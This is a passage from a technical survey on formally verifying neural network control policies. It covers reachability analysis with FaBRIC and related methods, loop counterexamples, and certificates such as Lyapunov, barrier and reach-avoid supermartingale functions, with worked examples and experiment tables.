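Checking an initial set against the finished boxes took less than 0.1 seconds. A second initial set, further from the goal, failed the test with any number of samples. The paper labels this set unsafe, but an initial set that is not fully inside an inner approximation may still reach the goal. Showing that the policy fails from this set would require a simulated run that starts in it and misses the goal.

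The seventh step took more than half the total time, because the solver has to handle seven linked copies of the network and the dynamics. Sidrane and Tumova call this the method's main limitation and suggest restarting from an intermediate set every few steps, as OVERT does in the forward direction.

### FaBRIC: narrowing down where to look

In January 2026, Akinwande and colleagues outlined a different way to find inner sets and a plan for combining forward and backward analysis, but they had not finished evaluating either. The full version, FaBRIC, followed in March. It starts with an outer set even when the property to verify is reaching a goal. Every state in the must-reach set is also in the may-reach set, so an outer approximation of the may-reach set limits where to search for the inner set.

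FaBRIC computes the outer set as Rober and colleagues do, by minimising and maximising each state coordinate while constraining the next state to lie in the target. It encodes the network as mixed-integer constraints and bounds the dynamics with a method from *Verifying Nonlinear Neural Feedback Systems using Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2026). It doesn't require limits on the commands, but it does require an operating domain, a box containing every state the system should ever occupy.

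The first result is usually loose because the bounds on the dynamics have to hold over the whole domain. In a step called domain refinement, FaBRIC makes this result the new domain, computes tighter bounds there, and solves the problems again. This helps because bounds on a curve tighten quickly as the range shrinks. FaBRIC stops when the result's volume hardly improves or after ten rounds.

Akinwande and colleagues tested FaBRIC on three systems: the TORA cart and the Unicycle, with four state variables each, and an aircraft attitude controller with six. For each system they trained networks of three sizes to copy an expert controller. They compared the outer sets with those from HyBReach-MILP, the method of Rober and colleagues for nonlinear systems. The times and volumes for five steps with the medium networks are:

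| System | HyBReach-MILP | FaBRIC, no refinement | FaBRIC, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 1.1 s, 0.14 | 2.6 s, 0.16 | 5.2 s, 0.041 |
| Unicycle | 4,981 s, 1,700 | 55 s, 151 | 125 s, 42 |
| Attitude | 1,903 s, 373,000 | 91 s, 25,700 | 1,060 s, 125 |

The whole operating domain for attitude control has a volume of about 593,000, so HyBReach-MILP's set excludes little more than a third of it. Part of the difference comes from the 900-second limit on each solver call. HyBReach-MILP often reached that limit and had to use the loose bounds the solver had proved so far. Refinement took longer for the other Unicycle networks, at 1,611 and 1,898 seconds, than for the one in the table.

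An outer set covers only states in the operating domain. The printed domain for the Unicycle limits the speed to between −1 and 1, but the runs start at about 1.5. This doesn't invalidate a goal proof, which relies on the inner set. But an avoidance proof could miss a car heading for the obstacle at a speed above 1, unless the car has slowed to 1 or less by the time the forward and backward analyses meet.

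### Three ways to propose an inner set

FaBRIC can look for a box of successful states inside the outer set in three ways.

SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its centre, with a separate factor for each coordinate, until all possible next states fit in the target. For policy A and the target [0, 1], suppose the outer box is [0.6, 2.2], with its centre at 1.4. The true set is [1, 2], but the largest box that SHARP can find is [1, 1.8], because the centre can't move. SHARP also has to run a forward reachability computation for every size it tries.

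CRISP spreads sample points over the outer set and keeps those whose next states are in the target. It then finds the largest box within the convex hull (the smallest convex shape that contains these points). The box can be centred anywhere. If the true set is a ring, the hull also includes the hole.

CLEAN instead uses the samples that failed, and finds the largest box in the outer set that contains none of them. This can handle a ring, but the problem gets harder with every failed sample. Each one has to lie outside the box in at least one coordinate, and choosing that coordinate requires binary variables.

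Both CRISP and CLEAN measure the size of a box by the sum of its half-widths, because this keeps the optimisation simpler than using the volume. The measure can favour thin boxes. For example, a 10 by 0.1 box scores 5.05, while a 4 by 4 box scores 4 despite having 16 times the area.

A box from CRISP or CLEAN may contain failing states between the samples, so FaBRIC computes an outer approximation of the states that can follow from anywhere in the box. If this approximation lies inside the target, the box is a valid inner set, even if the samples were badly placed. If not, FaBRIC searches within the rejected box, trying again up to ten times before returning the empty set. To go further back, it uses each inner set as the target for the step before, so missing successful states at one step also makes the earlier sets smaller.

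Akinwande and colleagues compared the three methods with their own implementation of BURNS, again for five steps. Each solver call had a limit of 600 seconds. The results for the medium networks were:

| System | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 33 s, 0.00064 | 6.7 s, 0.000019 | 8.8 s, 0.00038 | 6.8 s, 0.0000024 |
| Unicycle | 1,524 s, zero volume | 126 s, 0.0059 | 117 s, 0.034 | 36 s, 0.015 |
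| Attitude | failed | 18,528 s, 0.00013 | 5,724 s, 0.00067 | 14,280 s, 0.00045 |

BURNS found the largest sets for TORA but none with any volume for the other two systems. For attitude control, it had difficulty finding even one successful starting state from which to grow a box. It drew up to 50 million samples from the six-dimensional domain, and there was not enough memory for more. CRISP and CLEAN avoid much of this problem by sampling only the outer set, which for attitude control is thousands of times smaller than the domain. CRISP gave the largest of FaBRIC's own sets in every case except the large Unicycle network, where CLEAN's was nearly twice as large.

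These sets are small. The Unicycle's goal has a volume of 1, while CRISP's best set five steps earlier has a volume of 0.034, the same as a four-dimensional box with sides of 0.43. The volumes alone do not show how much of the true must-reach set the boxes cover, and Akinwande and colleagues do not estimate this, although there is such an estimate for BURNS.

### Meeting in the middle

An inner set this small would rarely contain the whole initial set many steps before the goal. FaBRIC therefore runs the forward analysis for F steps from the initial set and the backward analysis for only B steps from the goal. If the outer approximation of the reachable set at step F lies within the inner approximation of the B-step must-reach set, every run is in the goal at step F + B.

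Under policy B, the states at step 2 fill [0, 3], which is also the goal's two-step must-reach set, so all runs are in the goal at step 4. Because the two sets are equal, this check leaves no room for error, but a later deadline or a larger goal would leave some. In the earlier forward example with the goal [−0.5, 1], the tool's enclosure at step 2 was [−0.1, 3.2]. It fits in the three-step must-reach set [−0.5, 4], which proves that all runs are in the goal at step 5.

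The joining test fails for policy A however the engineer divides the steps, because the forward set is always wider than the must-reach set. Combining the joining test with the union test would solve this. At step 1 the runs fill [1, 4], which lies in the union of the must-reach sets for one, two and three more steps, so every run reaches the goal by step 4. Akinwande and colleagues test only one must-reach set.

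FaBRIC checks that the forward sets up to step F do not intersect the avoid set. It also checks that the forward set at step F does not intersect the outer approximation of the may-reach set for any of the remaining B steps.

In the experiments, the backward analysis covered the last 5 of 20 steps for TORA, 3 of 50 for the Unicycle and 2 of 10 for attitude control. Akinwande and colleagues chose these numbers themselves and leave an automatic choice to future work. They used CRISP for the inner sets and compared FaBRIC with running their polyhedral-enclosure method forwards over the whole horizon. The times in seconds for the medium networks were:

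| System | Forward only, goal and avoidance | FaBRIC, goal | FaBRIC, avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 |
| Unicycle | 1,158 | 261 | 260 |
| Attitude | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 |

A single forward run checks both properties, whereas FaBRIC needs a separate run for each. With its two run times added together, FaBRIC was 2.2 to 3.7 times faster than forward analysis on the three Unicycle networks. For attitude control it took about twice as long, mostly because finding and checking the inner sets for the goal takes extra time. On TORA, forward analysis was so fast that the backward steps only added work.

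Forward analysis completed all nine cases on its own, so the experiments show that FaBRIC can save time but not that it can prove a goal forward analysis cannot. The saving depends on the forward tool. In the CLIPPER experiments, CORA proved a similar Unicycle claim much faster than FaBRIC using forward analysis alone, although with a different network and goal.

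## Proving arrival without a time limit

If a joint feasibility query for a deadline T returns SAT in an exact model, some run does not reach the goal within T steps, but it may still arrive at step T + 1. The engineer can then try later deadlines, and if one of them works for all runs, an exact solver with enough time will eventually return UNSAT. But if some run never arrives, every query returns SAT, and the engineer never learns whether a later deadline would have worked.

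Some policies always reach the goal, but no single time limit covers every start. Suppose policy A, which lowers the position by 1 at every step, may start anywhere above 1, with no upper limit. Every run enters the goal [0, 1], but the run from 1,000 takes 999 steps, and for any T some start takes longer. The query for a run that hasn't reached the goal within T steps is therefore SAT for every T, even though every run eventually reaches it.

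### No algorithm decides every case

Akintunde and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide for every policy and environment whether the system eventually reaches its goal. This remains true if the environment is deterministic and there is only one starting state. They show that a closed loop can simulate any computer program, so an algorithm that decided arrival could also decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which is known to be impossible.

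The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The state of the closed loop consists of four numbers: the machine's internal state, the symbol it is reading, and the tape to the left and to the right of that symbol. Each side is a decimal whose first digit is the symbol nearest the machine. If the tape reads 1, 2, 0, 2, 1 and the machine is at the 0, both sides are 0.21. If the machine then replaces the 0 with a 1 and moves right, the left side becomes (1 + 0.21)/10 = 0.121, the current symbol becomes 2, and the right side becomes 10 × 0.21 − 2 = 0.1.

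Apart from looking up the machine's next action, the only difficult operation is reading the first digit. This requires rounding down, and a ReLU network can't compute a function that jumps. Akintunde and colleagues avoid the problem by using only the digits 0, 1 and 2. After multiplication by ten, a number that starts with 1 is at most 1.222…, and one that starts with 2 is at least 2, so the network's output can rise gradually from 1 to 2 between those values. The goal is the machine's halting state, so the system reaches it exactly when the program stops.

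The theorem rules out a method that works for all systems, but an engineer may still be able to determine whether a particular system reaches its goal, as with policy A. The theorem also assumes that states can have unlimited decimal places. If a computer stores four state variables in 32 bits each, there are 2¹²⁸ possible states, so every deterministic run must eventually repeat one. An algorithm could in principle follow each run until it repeats a state, but there are far too many states for this to be practical.

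Whether the policy reaches its goal becomes decidable when there is a deadline. Akintunde and colleagues also consider a richer language of bounded requirements, which can alternate between "for every next state" and "there is a next state". They prove that checking these requirements is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it takes a very long time. They also prove an upper bound of coNEXPTIME, which allows exponential time for checking a counterexample. Their encoding may need a separate copy of the remaining constraints for every outcome at every step, so three outcomes per step can produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 copies after ten steps. Checking that every trajectory arrives by a deadline avoids this growth because a counterexample is a single trajectory.

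### Loops as counterexamples

An infinite failing run has a finite description if it returns to an earlier state. Suppose a policy moves down by 1.5 from any position above 1 and up by 1.5 from any position below 0. Starting at 2.7, the system moves to 1.2, −0.3, 1.2, −0.3 and so on. The first four states are enough to prove that the run never enters the goal [0, 1], because the policy always responds to 1.2 in the same way.

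In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) search for loops that avoid the goal. Their feasibility query looks for a sequence of k states that begins in the initial set, follows the closed loop, never enters the goal and ends in a state it has already visited. If the model is exact, a SAT answer refutes arrival for every deadline. They suggest starting with a small k and increasing it as time allows.

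The tool whiRL checks learned policies for computer systems, such as one that decides how fast to send data over the internet. That policy should eventually raise its sending rate if network conditions stay excellent. The policy's input is a list of recent measurements, and each step shifts the list by one place and adds a new measurement. If the measurements stay constant, all the entries soon become equal and the input repeats. A policy that doesn't raise its rate for that input has entered a loop.

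The query needs k copies of the network, which can raise the worst-case number of ReLU combinations from 2ⁿ to 2ᵏⁿ for a network with n units. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore focus on computer systems, whose policies are often small. The sending-rate policy has 48 neurons, and a policy for video streaming has 384.

Like other counterexamples, a loop may be spurious if the model is loose. If the state includes a running counter, no state ever repeats, so there are no loops to find even when the rest of the state cycles. For such systems, Eliyahu and colleagues instead check whether the policy can stay outside the good states for a chosen number of steps, which reintroduces a time limit.

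UNSAT proves only that there is no loop within k steps, not that every run reaches the goal, because a run can miss the goal forever without repeating a state. For example, if the goal is [0, 1] and the policy always moves the system halfway towards 1, a run starting at 3 goes to 2, 1.5, 1.25 and so on, getting closer to the goal but never entering it. Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge that their search can't find such failures.

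### A quantity that runs out

To prove arrival without a deadline, an engineer can look for a quantity that falls at every step outside the goal and cannot fall forever. This is the well-foundedness argument that Alpern and Schneider identified for liveness properties. For a controlled system, the quantity is a function V of the state, called a certificate. It needs a domain D, which is a set of states containing the initial set and the goal, and it must satisfy three conditions:

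1. From every state in D outside the goal, every possible next state is also in D.
2. Every such step lowers V by at least ε, a fixed number greater than 0.
3. At every state in D outside the goal, V is at least some number m.

Suppose a trajectory is outside the goal at all steps from 0 to t. It has stayed in D, so V has fallen by at least ε at each of the t steps:

m ≤ V(x_t) ≤ V(x₀) − tε, and therefore t ≤ (V(x₀) − m)/ε.

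The trajectory must therefore enter the goal by the first step greater than (V(x₀) − m)/ε. If V has a maximum on the initial set, replacing V(x₀) with that maximum gives a deadline that holds for every initial state.

For policy A with starts in [2, 5], V(x) = x is a valid certificate with D = [0, 5] and ε = 1. A run that was outside the goal at all steps from 0 to 4 would have x₄ ≤ 5 − 4 = 1. But V is greater than 1 everywhere in D outside the goal, so every run arrives by step 4. The proof works even though there is no step at which all the runs are in the goal together, because the certificate's conditions only relate each state to the states that can follow it. The same V also works if the step length can vary between 0.9 and 1. With ε = 0.9, a run still outside the goal at step 5 would have x₅ ≤ 0.5, which is again impossible, so every run arrives by step 5.

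The same V works when the starting states have no upper limit. With D = [0, ∞), all three conditions still hold, so every run reaches the goal, even though every query with a deadline is SAT.

The domain condition matters when a step can jump over the goal. Suppose the policy lowers the position by 1.5 instead of 1. V(x) = x falls faster, but the run from 2.7 goes to 1.2, then to −0.3, and then keeps moving away from the goal. With D = [0, 5], the check fails at 1.2 because the next state is outside D. Extending D to the whole line fixes this, but then V has no lower bound outside the goal. The distance from the middle of the goal, |x − 0.5|, is bounded below, but it rises from 0.7 to 0.8 in the step from 1.2 to −0.3. No other V can work either, because the run never reaches the goal.

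V must also fall by at least a fixed positive amount at every step. If the policy moves the system halfway towards 1 at each step, V(x) = x always falls, but by less each time, and the system never reaches the goal.

#### Checking one step instead of many

To check a certificate, a solver searches for a state in D outside the goal from which one step either fails to lower V by at least ε or leaves D. The query covers only that step, however long the runs are. It contains one copy of the policy and two copies of V, one for the current state and one for the next. The lower bound on V needs a separate check, but any continuous function is bounded below on a closed, bounded domain.

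Control engineers have long used a similar tool, the Lyapunov function V, to prove that a system settles at a resting point. Li and colleagues require that V be zero at the resting point, be positive elsewhere, and decrease at every step from any other state. These conditions prove that nearby trajectories converge to the resting point, but a trajectory can converge without ever reaching the goal. For example, the halfway policy converges to 1, which is on the edge of the goal, but never gets there. If the goal also contains a small region around the resting point, every trajectory that converges to that point must enter the goal.

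In an example with two state variables, Li and colleagues require V to fall by 10% at each step, but they allow a tolerance of one millionth because V can't fall further at the resting point. If V starts at 1 and the goal contains every state where V is at most 0.01, the trajectory arrives within 44 steps, provided it stays in the region where the condition holds. Their verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, bounds the change in V over the region and returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

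### Avoiding unsafe states on the way

With extra conditions, the same function can also prove that the system avoids unsafe states before it arrives. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, use two levels α > β and require that:

- V(x) ≤ β at every state in the initial set;
- from every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β, the next step lowers V by at least ε;
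- V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state.

V starts at or below β and can only fall until the run reaches the goal, so the run can't enter an unsafe state on the way. If V has a lower bound, the run must also reach the goal. A separate domain condition is unnecessary because the states with V(x) ≤ β serve as the domain, and the run stays within them as V falls.

For policy A with a wall at [−2, −1], the engineer can set V(x) = x for x ≥ 0 and V(x) = 10 for x < 0, with β = 5, α = 10 and ε = 1. All the conditions hold, so every run from [2, 5] reaches [0, 1] without first touching the wall. If the steps were 1.5 long, the step from 1.2 to −0.3 would raise V from 1.2 to 10, and the check would fail.

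Mandal and colleagues define the task as avoiding unsafe states at every step, but their conditions guarantee this only until the run reaches the goal.

### Training a certificate

In a deterministic model where every run arrives, the number of steps left until arrival is always a certificate, because it falls by exactly 1 at each step. But this function is usually hard to write down, and it jumps from one whole number to the next, which a ReLU network can't reproduce exactly. An engineer can instead find a smoother certificate, such as V(x) = x for policy A, by training a neural network.

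Mandal and colleagues train V on sampled states. The training penalty increases when V is above β at a starting state, or when V falls by less than ε at a sampled state where the second condition applies. They add a margin of about 0.0001 to both requirements and weight the second ten times as heavily because it is harder to satisfy.

A penalty of zero shows only that the conditions hold at the sampled states, so a network verifier called Marabou then searches the remaining states for violations. If it finds one, Mandal and colleagues sample several points near it, add them to the training data and train again. Using several points is meant to correct V throughout the neighbourhood instead of at a single state. They repeat this cycle, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), until Marabou finds no violation.

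The cycle retrains both the policy and V, so the proof applies to the retrained policy, not the original. If the policy must not change, the engineer can train V alone, but this leaves less freedom to remove violations.

A violation shows that V is not a certificate, but the policy may still reach the goal. For example, V(x) = |x − 3| fails the check for policy A at 2.5, where V rises from 0.5 to 1.5, but the run from 2.5 still arrives two steps later. If training never produces a valid certificate, the cause may be the policy, a network too small to represent V, or bad luck in training.

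#### Fixing the values in the goal and the unsafe set

Mandal and colleagues make training easier with what they call filtering. They set V to −10 throughout the goal and to 1.2 in every unsafe state, and use the neural network only for the remaining states. With β = 1 and α = 1.00001, the third condition then holds automatically. The low value in the goal also helps with the second condition. An untrained network might give some goal states a high value, so that V would rise on a step into the goal.

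For each remaining state with V(x) ≤ β, the verifier checks that the next state is safe and either is in the goal or has a value of V at least ε lower. A step into the goal doesn't have to lower V, because the run has already arrived.

### The docking spacecraft

Mandal and colleagues tested their method on a spacecraft that has to dock with another one. The model has two position coordinates and two velocities. The spacecraft has a mass of 12 kg, and its thrusters can apply up to 1 newton in either direction along each axis. Its speed must not exceed 0.2 metres per second plus a small allowance that grows with distance from the target. This limit is a curved function of the state, so the team used OVERT to approximate it with linear constraints.

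Verification required a simpler controller than the one in the original benchmark. According to the appendix, Mandal and colleagues replaced the smooth tanh units with ReLUs and reduced each of the two hidden layers from 256 units to 20. They cut the starting distance for the initial training from 150 metres to 5 metres, and removed the speed and the speed limit from the network's inputs because both are nonlinear functions of the state. They also changed the reward to discourage spiral paths.

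The original goal is a circle one metre across. The proof uses a square inside it with sides of 0.7 metres, which linear constraints can describe exactly. A policy that reaches the square therefore also reaches the circle.

In 4,000 simulated runs per network size, done before any certificates were trained, a controller with two layers of 32 units always docked, in 59 steps on average, but met the safety requirement in only 5% of runs. A controller with two layers of 64 units docked and met the safety requirement in every run. All sizes took 50 to 60 steps on average, except the smallest, which were much slower. Unrolling the controller with two layers of 20 units for 50 steps would put 2,000 ReLUs in a single query. A one-step query contains 160, with 40 for the controller and 120 for the two copies of the certificate V, which has two layers of 30 units.

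The experiment consisted of five attempts for each of five starting regions, with a limit of 12 hours per attempt. The regions were squares around the target, the smallest spanning −1 to 1 metre in each coordinate and the largest −5 to 5 metres. Without filtering, only one of the 25 attempts succeeded, for the smallest square. With filtering, all five attempts succeeded for the square from −2 to 2 metres and two succeeded for −3 to 3, but none did for the larger squares.

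### Chaining proofs

To cover larger regions, Mandal and colleagues divided the journey into stages, each with its own controller and certificate. The last stage brings the spacecraft from a small square to the dock. The stage before it starts from a larger square and only has to reach a state where the last stage's certificate is at most β, because the last controller is guaranteed to reach the dock from any such state. A simple rule switches to the next controller when the spacecraft completes a stage.

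The table shows some of the results. Each total includes the fastest successful attempt at every stage trained earlier, plus the fastest, average or slowest successful attempt at the newest one.

| Starting square, in metres | Certificates | Fastest | Average | Slowest | Successes at newest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 1 | 1.2 h | 1.9 h | 2.3 h | 5 of 5 |
| −3 to 3 | 1 | 1.0 h | 1.8 h | 2.7 h | 2 of 5 |
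| −5 to 5 | 3 | 2.0 h | 2.7 h | 3.3 h | 5 of 5 |
| −7 to 7 | 3 | 2.5 h | 2.8 h | 3.0 h | 5 of 5 |
| −11 to 11 | 5 | 5.7 h | 7.7 h | 9.1 h | 5 of 5 |

Chaining extended the proof from squares 6 metres wide to squares 22 metres wide. The total computing effort was greater than the reported times, which exclude slower and failed attempts at earlier stages. Mandal and colleagues chose the intermediate squares themselves and leave a general method for choosing them to future work.

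The certificates prove that the spacecraft arrives but give a very weak deadline. V only has to fall by ε = 0.0000001 at each step, so the proven limit is ten million steps for every unit by which V can fall. The simulated runs took about 50 steps. An engineer who needs a useful deadline would have to train for a larger ε or verify the deadline separately.

#### Chaining proofs with deadlines

Proofs with deadlines can be chained in the same way. If every trajectory from set I reaches set M within T₁ steps, and every trajectory from M reaches the goal within T₂ steps, then every trajectory from I reaches the goal within T₁ + T₂ steps. Under policy A, every run from [3, 5] reaches [2, 3] within two steps, and every run from [2, 3] reaches [0, 1] within two more. Together these proofs show that every run from [2, 5] reaches [0, 1] within four steps, although no query covers more than two.

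The goal of the first proof must lie entirely inside the initial set of the second. If the first proof only showed arrival in [1.5, 3], a run might arrive at 1.8, which the second proof doesn't cover. This containment must hold in every coordinate, because a spacecraft may reach the right position at a speed too high for the next stage. If each stage has its own policy, the system must also detect arrival and switch policies at once, because the first policy may otherwise steer it back out of the intermediate set.

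If the policy and the model depend only on the state and not on time, the trajectories don't have to reach the intermediate set at the same step. The second proof then applies to each trajectory from the step at which it arrives.

### Staying in the goal and returning to it

The one-step check for reach-and-stay, which verifies that no state in the goal has a successor outside the goal, also works without a time limit. Control engineers call a set that passes this check forward invariant.

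A goal that restricts only position is usually not invariant, because a vehicle just inside the edge and moving outwards will be outside at the next step, however well the policy brakes. The certificate may provide a smaller set that is invariant. Suppose that every state with V(x) ≤ c is in the goal, and that the next value of V from each of these states is also at most c. These states then form an invariant set. If V also falls by at least ε at every step until the trajectory reaches this set, the system reaches the goal and eventually stays there.

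A weaker check is enough if the system is allowed to leave the goal briefly. With a certificate like Mandal and colleagues', the engineer can check that from every goal state, the next state has V(x) ≤ β. A trajectory that leaves the goal is then still in the region where V must decrease, so it must return. Because every unsafe state has V(x) ≥ α, the trajectory also avoids the unsafe set forever, which the original conditions don't guarantee. Policy A fails this check in the wall example because it moves from 0.5 to −0.5, where V is 10.

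#### Goals to visit again and again

Some tasks have several goals that the system must keep visiting, like the robot that has to visit two offices infinitely often. The certificate must then also depend on which office comes next. Suppose the offices are at [0, 1] and [4, 5] on a line, and the robot moves one unit per step towards the next one. Let V be the robot's position x while it heads for [0, 1], and 5 − x while it heads for [4, 5]. V falls by 1 at every step until the robot arrives. The robot then turns to the other office, and V may jump back up.

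V never goes below 0 in the interval [0, 5], so it can't fall forever, and the robot must always reach the next office. The robot therefore visits both offices infinitely often. The same idea extends to many omega-regular requirements, which are requirements on infinite runs that a machine with finitely many memory states can check. The certificate then depends on both the system's state and the machine's memory. V may rise only when the run makes the kind of progress that must happen infinitely often, such as reaching the next office.

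### Several vehicles at once

A single certificate for a group of vehicles takes every vehicle's state as input, so the network and the region to check grow with each added vehicle. In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) instead give each vehicle its own function Vᵢ, which depends only on that vehicle's state. They use continuous time, so the conditions bound the rate of change of Vᵢ rather than its decrease over one step. The bound for each vehicle may depend on the values of its neighbours' functions.

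For two vehicles, the conditions could be

rate of change of V₁ ≤ −2V₁ + V₂,

rate of change of V₂ ≤ V₁ − 2V₂.

If V₁ is 0.1 and V₂ is 1, the first condition lets V₁ rise at a rate of up to 0.8. The first vehicle may therefore move away from its goal for a while, for instance to make room for the second. But adding the two conditions shows that V₁ + V₂ must fall at a rate of at least V₁ + V₂, so the total shrinks exponentially and both vehicles converge to their resting points. In general, Zhou and colleagues require that the matrix of these coefficients has no negative entries for neighbours and that all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. Only vehicles currently within communication range count as neighbours, so the condition changes as the group moves.

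Each resting point lies inside an open goal set, with some room around it, so each vehicle eventually enters its goal and stays there. A second set of functions is zero or positive in safe states. Conditions on their rates of change prevent these functions from becoming negative, which guarantees avoidance for all time, including after arrival.

Zhou and colleagues start with a controller trained by reinforcement learning or imitation and use counterexamples to retrain it together with the certificates. Their verification conditions also allow for errors in the model of the dynamics. For larger groups, they reuse controllers and certificates from a smaller group whose vehicles interact in the same pattern. They tested the method in simulations of cooperating robots and of vehicles driving in a convoy. The conditions require every vehicle to converge to a single resting point from any state,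 which is stricter than reaching a goal. A policy that reliably enters the goal but keeps moving around inside it would fail them.

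## Proving arrival with a stated probability

The certificates described so far must fall at every possible step, however unlikely the disturbance behind it. They can't prove arrival if a gust may cancel any of policy A's steps, because a run from 3 could then stay there forever. But suppose that a gust cancels each step with a probability of 10%. The run from 3 needs two steps without a gust to reach the goal [0, 1]. The probability that it has not arrived is 19% after two steps, 0.37% after four and about one in 100 million after ten. This probability never becomes zero, so there is no deadline by which arrival is certain. But it approaches zero as the number of steps grows, so the run eventually arrives with probability one.

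This calculation assumes that gusts are independent from one step to the next. The discrete-time methods below make the same assumption and also require the probability of each disturbance.

If there is an avoid set, a series of gusts may push the system into it, so the probability of success is usually below one. The proof must then show that, from every start in the initial set, the system has probability at least p of reaching the goal without first entering the avoid set. The bound applies to each start separately, so a high probability of success from most starts can't make up for a low one from another.

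### Falling on average

The expected value of a random quantity is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. From 3, the gusty system moves to 2 with probability 0.9 and stays at 3 with probability 0.1, so its expected next position is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1. The position falls by 0.9 on average, although one time in ten it doesn't fall at all.

A sequence of random values is a supermartingale if the expected next value is never higher than the current one. An example is the money of a gambler who plays only games that are fair or worse. The gambler may win for a while, but the probability of a large win is limited, and the same limit applies to the probability that a system drifts into its avoid set.

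### The four conditions

Earlier methods for random systems mostly replaced the continuous states with a finite number of cells. The error grew with every step, so these methods only worked up to a fixed horizon. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, removed the time limit with a certificate that they call a reach-avoid supermartingale. For a probability p below 1, it is a continuous function V of the state that satisfies four conditions:

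1. V is at least 0 everywhere.
2. V is at most 1 on the initial set.
3. V is at least 1/(1 − p) on the avoid set.
4. From every state outside the goal where V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected next value of V is lower than the current value by at least ε, a fixed number greater than 0.

For p = 0.99, the third condition requires V to be at least 100 on the avoid set. V must therefore rise from at most 1 to at least 100 on any run that enters the avoid set, although V tends to fall.

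To see why this is unlikely, consider a gambler who starts with £1, plays only games that are fair or worse, can't go into debt and stops on reaching £100. On average, the gambler finishes with at most £1. If the chance of reaching £100 were greater than 1 in 100, those wins alone would bring the average above £1. Similarly, V reaches 1/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p. This result is called Ville's inequality.

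The average decrease of at least ε per step also ensures that, with probability 1, the run doesn't continue forever without reaching the goal or the avoid set. V starts at 1 or less and can't go below 0, so the expected number of steps before the run either reaches the goal or raises V to 1/(1 − p) is at most 1/ε. One of these therefore happens eventually with probability 1. Since the probability that V rises to 1/(1 − p) is at most 1 − p, the run reaches the goal safely with probability at least p.

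The method can't prove p = 1 when there is an avoid set, because 1/(1 − p) would be infinite. Without an avoid set, the third condition is unnecessary, and the system reaches the goal with probability one if V falls by ε in expectation everywhere outside the goal.

### A walk with two ends

Suppose a system starts at 5 and at each step moves down by 1 with probability 0.9 or up by 1 with probability 0.1. The goal is 1 and the avoid set is {10}.

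The simplest certificate is V(x) = x/5. It equals 1 at the start and 2 at 10, so setting 1/(1 − p) = 2 gives p = 0.5. The expected next position is x − 0.9 + 0.1 = x − 0.8, so V falls by 0.16 per step in expectation. This proves that the walk reaches the goal before 10 with probability at least 0.5, and that it ends after at most 1/0.16 = 6.25 steps on average.

A function that rises more steeply towards 10 proves much more. With V(x) = 3^(x − 5), a step down divides V by 3 and a step up multiplies it by 3, so the expected next value is

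0.9 × V/3 + 0.1 × 3V = 0.6V.

V therefore falls by 40% in expectation. The smallest fall outside the goal is at 2, where V is 1/27, so ε can be about 0.015. At 10, V is 243, which proves that the probability of arrival is at least 1 − 1/243.

| V(x) | V at 10 | Expected next value | Proved probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| x/5 | 2 | V − 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 3^(x − 5) | 243 | 0.6V | 0.996 |
| 8^(x − 5) | 32,768 | 0.9125V | 0.99997 |

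The exact probability, from the standard formula for such walks, is about 0.99998. The expected value of V would stay the same with a base of 9 and rise with a larger one. All three certificates in the table are valid for the same system, so a low proved probability may result from the choice of certificate rather than from the policy.

### Checking all states with a grid

For a neural network policy in continuous space, V is usually a neural network too, trained in the same train-and-check loop as certificates for systems without randomness. The fourth condition is the difficult one to check because there is no simple formula for the expected value of V at the next state. Žikelić and colleagues divide the possible disturbances into small ranges, bound V at the next state for each range, and add up the bounds, weighted by each range's probability.

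They do this only at the points of a grid and cover the states in between with Lipschitz constants, which are limits on how quickly a function can change. Let L_V, L_c and L_f be the constants of the certificate, the policy and the model. If every state is within a distance τ of a grid point, the argument goes as follows:

- Moving from the grid point to the state changes the command by at most L_c τ.
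- The state and the command together then change the next state by at most L_f (1 + L_c) τ.
- This changes V at the next state by at most L_V L_f (1 + L_c) τ, and V at the current state by at most L_V τ.

The total is Kτ, where K = L_V (L_f (1 + L_c) + 1). If the expected fall in V is more than Kτ at every grid point, V also falls in expectation at every state between them. For example, with L_V = 10, L_f = 1 and L_c = 2, K is 40. If the expected fall at the grid points is 0.1, τ must be less than 0.0025.

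Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, using networks with two layers of 128 units and a limit of three hours. They compared it with a simpler approach that first proves arrival while ignoring the avoid set, then rescales the resulting function and reads off what it proves about avoidance. The highest probabilities proved were:

| Task | Arrival first, avoidance afterwards | Both together |
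|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | no proof | 90.4% |

These proofs apply to policies that the method had retrained together with V. In a second experiment, Žikelić and colleagues started from policies with a fifth of the initial training. With the policy fixed, they found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When they retrained the policy, they proved arrival with probability 96.7% for the two-dimensional system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but they still found no certificate for the pendulum.

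### Logarithmic certificates

Proving a high probability requires a very steep certificate, which requires an extremely fine grid. If the initial set and the avoid set are 5 apart and p is 0.999999, V has to rise from 1 to a million over that distance, so its Lipschitz constant is at least about 200,000.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train a network to represent the logarithm of V instead. Writing L for this logarithm, the conditions become:

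- L is at most 0 on the initial set;
- L is at least ln(1/(1 − p)) on the avoid set;
- outside the goal, wherever L is below that level, ln E[exp(L(next state))] ≤ L(x) − ε, where E stands for the expected value.

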